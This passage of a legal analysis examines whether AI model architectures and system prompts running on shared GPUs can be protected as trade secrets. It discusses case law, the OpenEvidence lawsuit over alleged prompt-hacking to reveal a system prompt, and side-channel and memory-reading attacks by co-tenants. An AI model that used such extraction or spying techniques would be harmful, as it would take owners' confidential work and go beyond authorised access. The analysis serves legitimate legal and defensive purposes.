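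TRIPS lists breach of contract as a practice contrary to honest commerce. Under the EU directive, someone with a valid duty not to acquire a secret is not free to study a product to learn it. A model owner can therefore benefit from asking the operator to explicitly forbid all tenants from inferring anything about other tenants' work. An enterprise can put the same rule in its policy for internal users.

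The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court limited the second offence to people who obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. A co-tenant who times its own kernels opens no off-limits file, so a CFAA claim against it looks weak. A claim against someone who used GPUBreach to read another program's memory would be much stronger.

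The owner's position is also weaker here if an administrator has given every user permission to read the counters, because a user who reads them can then argue that the access was authorised.

### *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*

The lawsuit that came closest to testing these questions ended without resolving them. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in Massachusetts. It accused Pathway's co-founder of typing requests designed to make the service reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide a model's answers. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence also accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to get in.

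Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that querying a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra. It also argued that OpenEvidence hadn't identified a trade secret and that the CFAA doesn't apply to public websites (Pathway, 2025).

The judge never ruled on these arguments. Doximity, a larger company that OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025. It planned to pursue the same accusations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025).

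That case didn't settle the trade secret questions either. OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret claim against Doximity and relied on claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, according to the Taiwanese report *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026). In January 2026, Judge Richard Stearns allowed those claims and Doximity's counterclaims to proceed. The companies settled in October, while still exchanging evidence.

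The litigation left at least three questions open:

- whether information that a model gives out on request can still be a trade secret, which Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, raised while the case was pending;
- whether clever questioning is improper means or reverse engineering;
- whether breaking a service's terms affects the answer.

A ruling for Pathway wouldn't necessarily have protected a co-tenant spying on a model on a shared GPU. Pathway was using a service that OpenEvidence offered to outsiders, while the model's owner may not have offered the co-tenant any service. But OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway lied to gain access, and the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. A co-tenant doesn't have to lie to get onto the GPU, because it can rent its share under its own name.

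Later rulings haven't filled the gap. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI for the second time, without allowing xAI to amend it again. That case was about hiring, and Lin held that asking a new employee about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The criminal conviction of Linwei Ding doesn't fill the gap either, because it concerned copied documents.

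### What counts as reasonable

*Rockwell* is the leading case on how much protection an owner must provide. Rockwell kept its drawings in a vault and let only authorised employees into the building. Its 200 engineers and the outside workshops that made its parts signed confidentiality agreements. But people could copy the drawings, and Rockwell let workshops keep theirs after finishing a job, so tens of thousands of copies were in circulation. When a competitor turned out to have 100 of the drawings, a lower court ruled that Rockwell had been too careless to have a trade secret.

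The appeals court reversed that decision. Posner wrote that whether precautions are reasonable depends on balancing their costs and benefits, and that "perfect security is not optimum security". Tighter control would have made it harder for engineers and workshops to do their jobs. A judge should decide the question without a trial only in an extreme case.

Posner also explained why precautions matter as evidence. An owner who spends money on secrecy shows that the information is valuable. Strong precautions also make it less likely that a rival obtained the information lawfully. This second point helps a model owner, who may have to prove a timing attack indirectly because it leaves little trace. The point is less persuasive for an architecture than for a drawing, though, since another team can arrive at a similar design independently.

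Under *Rockwell*, an owner who gives a secret to someone who needs it for a limited purpose does not forfeit protection, and the recipient owes a duty of confidentiality. An operator that runs a model under a confidentiality agreement is in a similar position to Rockwell's workshops.

Sterne Kessler warns that cloud companies sometimes lease space in buildings that others run, so a secret may be held by a business the owner can't identify. The firm compares this to *Tax Track v. New Investor World* (2007), in which a company lost protection after its memo went to hundreds of people, many of them unidentified and bound by no agreement.

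Co-tenants are also unidentified, but the comparison with *Tax Track* is weaker for them because the company in that case handed people the memo, while a co-tenant has to extract the design from faint signals. The comparison is stronger if an enterprise displays detailed readings on a dashboard that every team can open, or stores saved profiles in a shared folder.

Encrypting stored data cannot fully protect a running model, because an ordinary GPU needs the weights unencrypted and attackers can use side channels while the model runs. Protecting a model in use also requires some form of isolation. Sterne Kessler calls encryption of stored data the one measure an owner can guarantee from end to end, which is too optimistic for a running model.

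Technical protection isn't enough by itself. Sterne Kessler describes *PPEX v. Buttonwood* (2021), in which a company had encrypted its customer list and required multifactor authentication. The court faulted the company for never telling its employees that the list was confidential. An AI company should therefore mark its design documents, limit who can read its model code and have those people sign agreements.

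### Two owners compared

Suppose two companies design the same unusual architecture. Both restrict access to their code and have confidentiality agreements with staff and operators. One runs its model on a time-sliced GPU where every user can read the performance counters. The other rents a dedicated GPU and uses confidential computing.

| Question | Time-sliced GPU with open counters | Dedicated GPU with confidential computing | Basis for the answer |
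|---|---|---|---|
| Can the design be a trade secret? | Yes, where it departs from published practice | The same | Statute and lawyers' opinion |
| Were the measures reasonable? | Doubtful; probably a question for a jury | Very likely | *Rockwell*, but no ruling applies it to GPUs |
| Would a co-tenant's spying be improper? | Arguable, but the owner ignored available defences | Very likely, if a signal still got through | Analogy with *Christopher* |
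| Could the operator's conduct count against the owner? | Possibly, under the control test | Less likely | Lawyers' opinion |

*Christopher* protects owners against spying that they couldn't reasonably have anticipated or prevented. Published attacks make spying on a time-sliced GPU easier to anticipate, which weakens the legal position of a company that runs its model on one. NVIDIA has warned administrators about opening GPU performance counters to users and has advised users with highly sensitive work to isolate it. A company that tells a court its architecture is among its most valuable assets will have trouble explaining why this advice didn't apply to it.

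The same research also helps that company. NVIDIA rated the 2018 flaw as low severity, and nobody is known to have stolen a design through a shared GPU. An expert could tell a jury that the risk to an original design was small when the company chose the cheaper service.

Posner's balance can be put into rough numbers. Suppose a leak of the architecture would cost the company $5 million and a dedicated GPU costs an extra $18,400 a year. The dedicated GPU is worth buying if it lowers the yearly chance of a leak by more than

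18,400 / 5,000,000 ≈ 0.37%.

If a leak would cost $500,000, the threshold rises to 3.7%. Nobody knows the real probability, so experts could disagree in good faith about time slicing. Leaving counters open is much harder to justify, because restricting them costs almost nothing.

It may also matter who opened access to the counters. A cloud customer could say that the operator never disclosed the access, although the customer could have asked. An enterprise that runs its own cluster cannot blame an outside operator, and its opponent could cite NIST's 2017 advice to keep sensitive containers on separate hosts as a published standard.

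Open counters could help a defendant who never used them to steal anything. Because reasonable measures are part of the definition of a trade secret, an engineer who copied the design onto a memory stick could argue that the open counters meant it was never a trade secret. DEV used a similar defence in *Rockwell*, where the alleged thieves were former employees and the company's loose handling of copies became the main issue. The engineer's argument would be weak if the company's other measures were sound, but it could still lengthen the case. A careless GPU setting may be more likely to come up in a case against an employee than in one over a side-channel theft, because no thefts of the second kind are known.

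The company with confidential computing has a much stronger case, even though attacks such as TEE.fail can defeat the technology. Those attacks require physical access to the server, and the law doesn't require perfect security. But the company does have to use the protection properly. If it never checked the GPU's attestation report before sending in the model, an opponent could argue that it failed to do so. Saved attestation reports would be good evidence that it did check.

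Isolation also doesn't affect what customers can learn through the company's public service. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a guide by practising lawyers, suggests that stronger defences against probing questions would keep a system prompt from leaking and strengthen the case for protecting it as a trade secret. The same reasoning should apply to an architecture, so the company would have to limit what its interface reveals as well as where its model runs.
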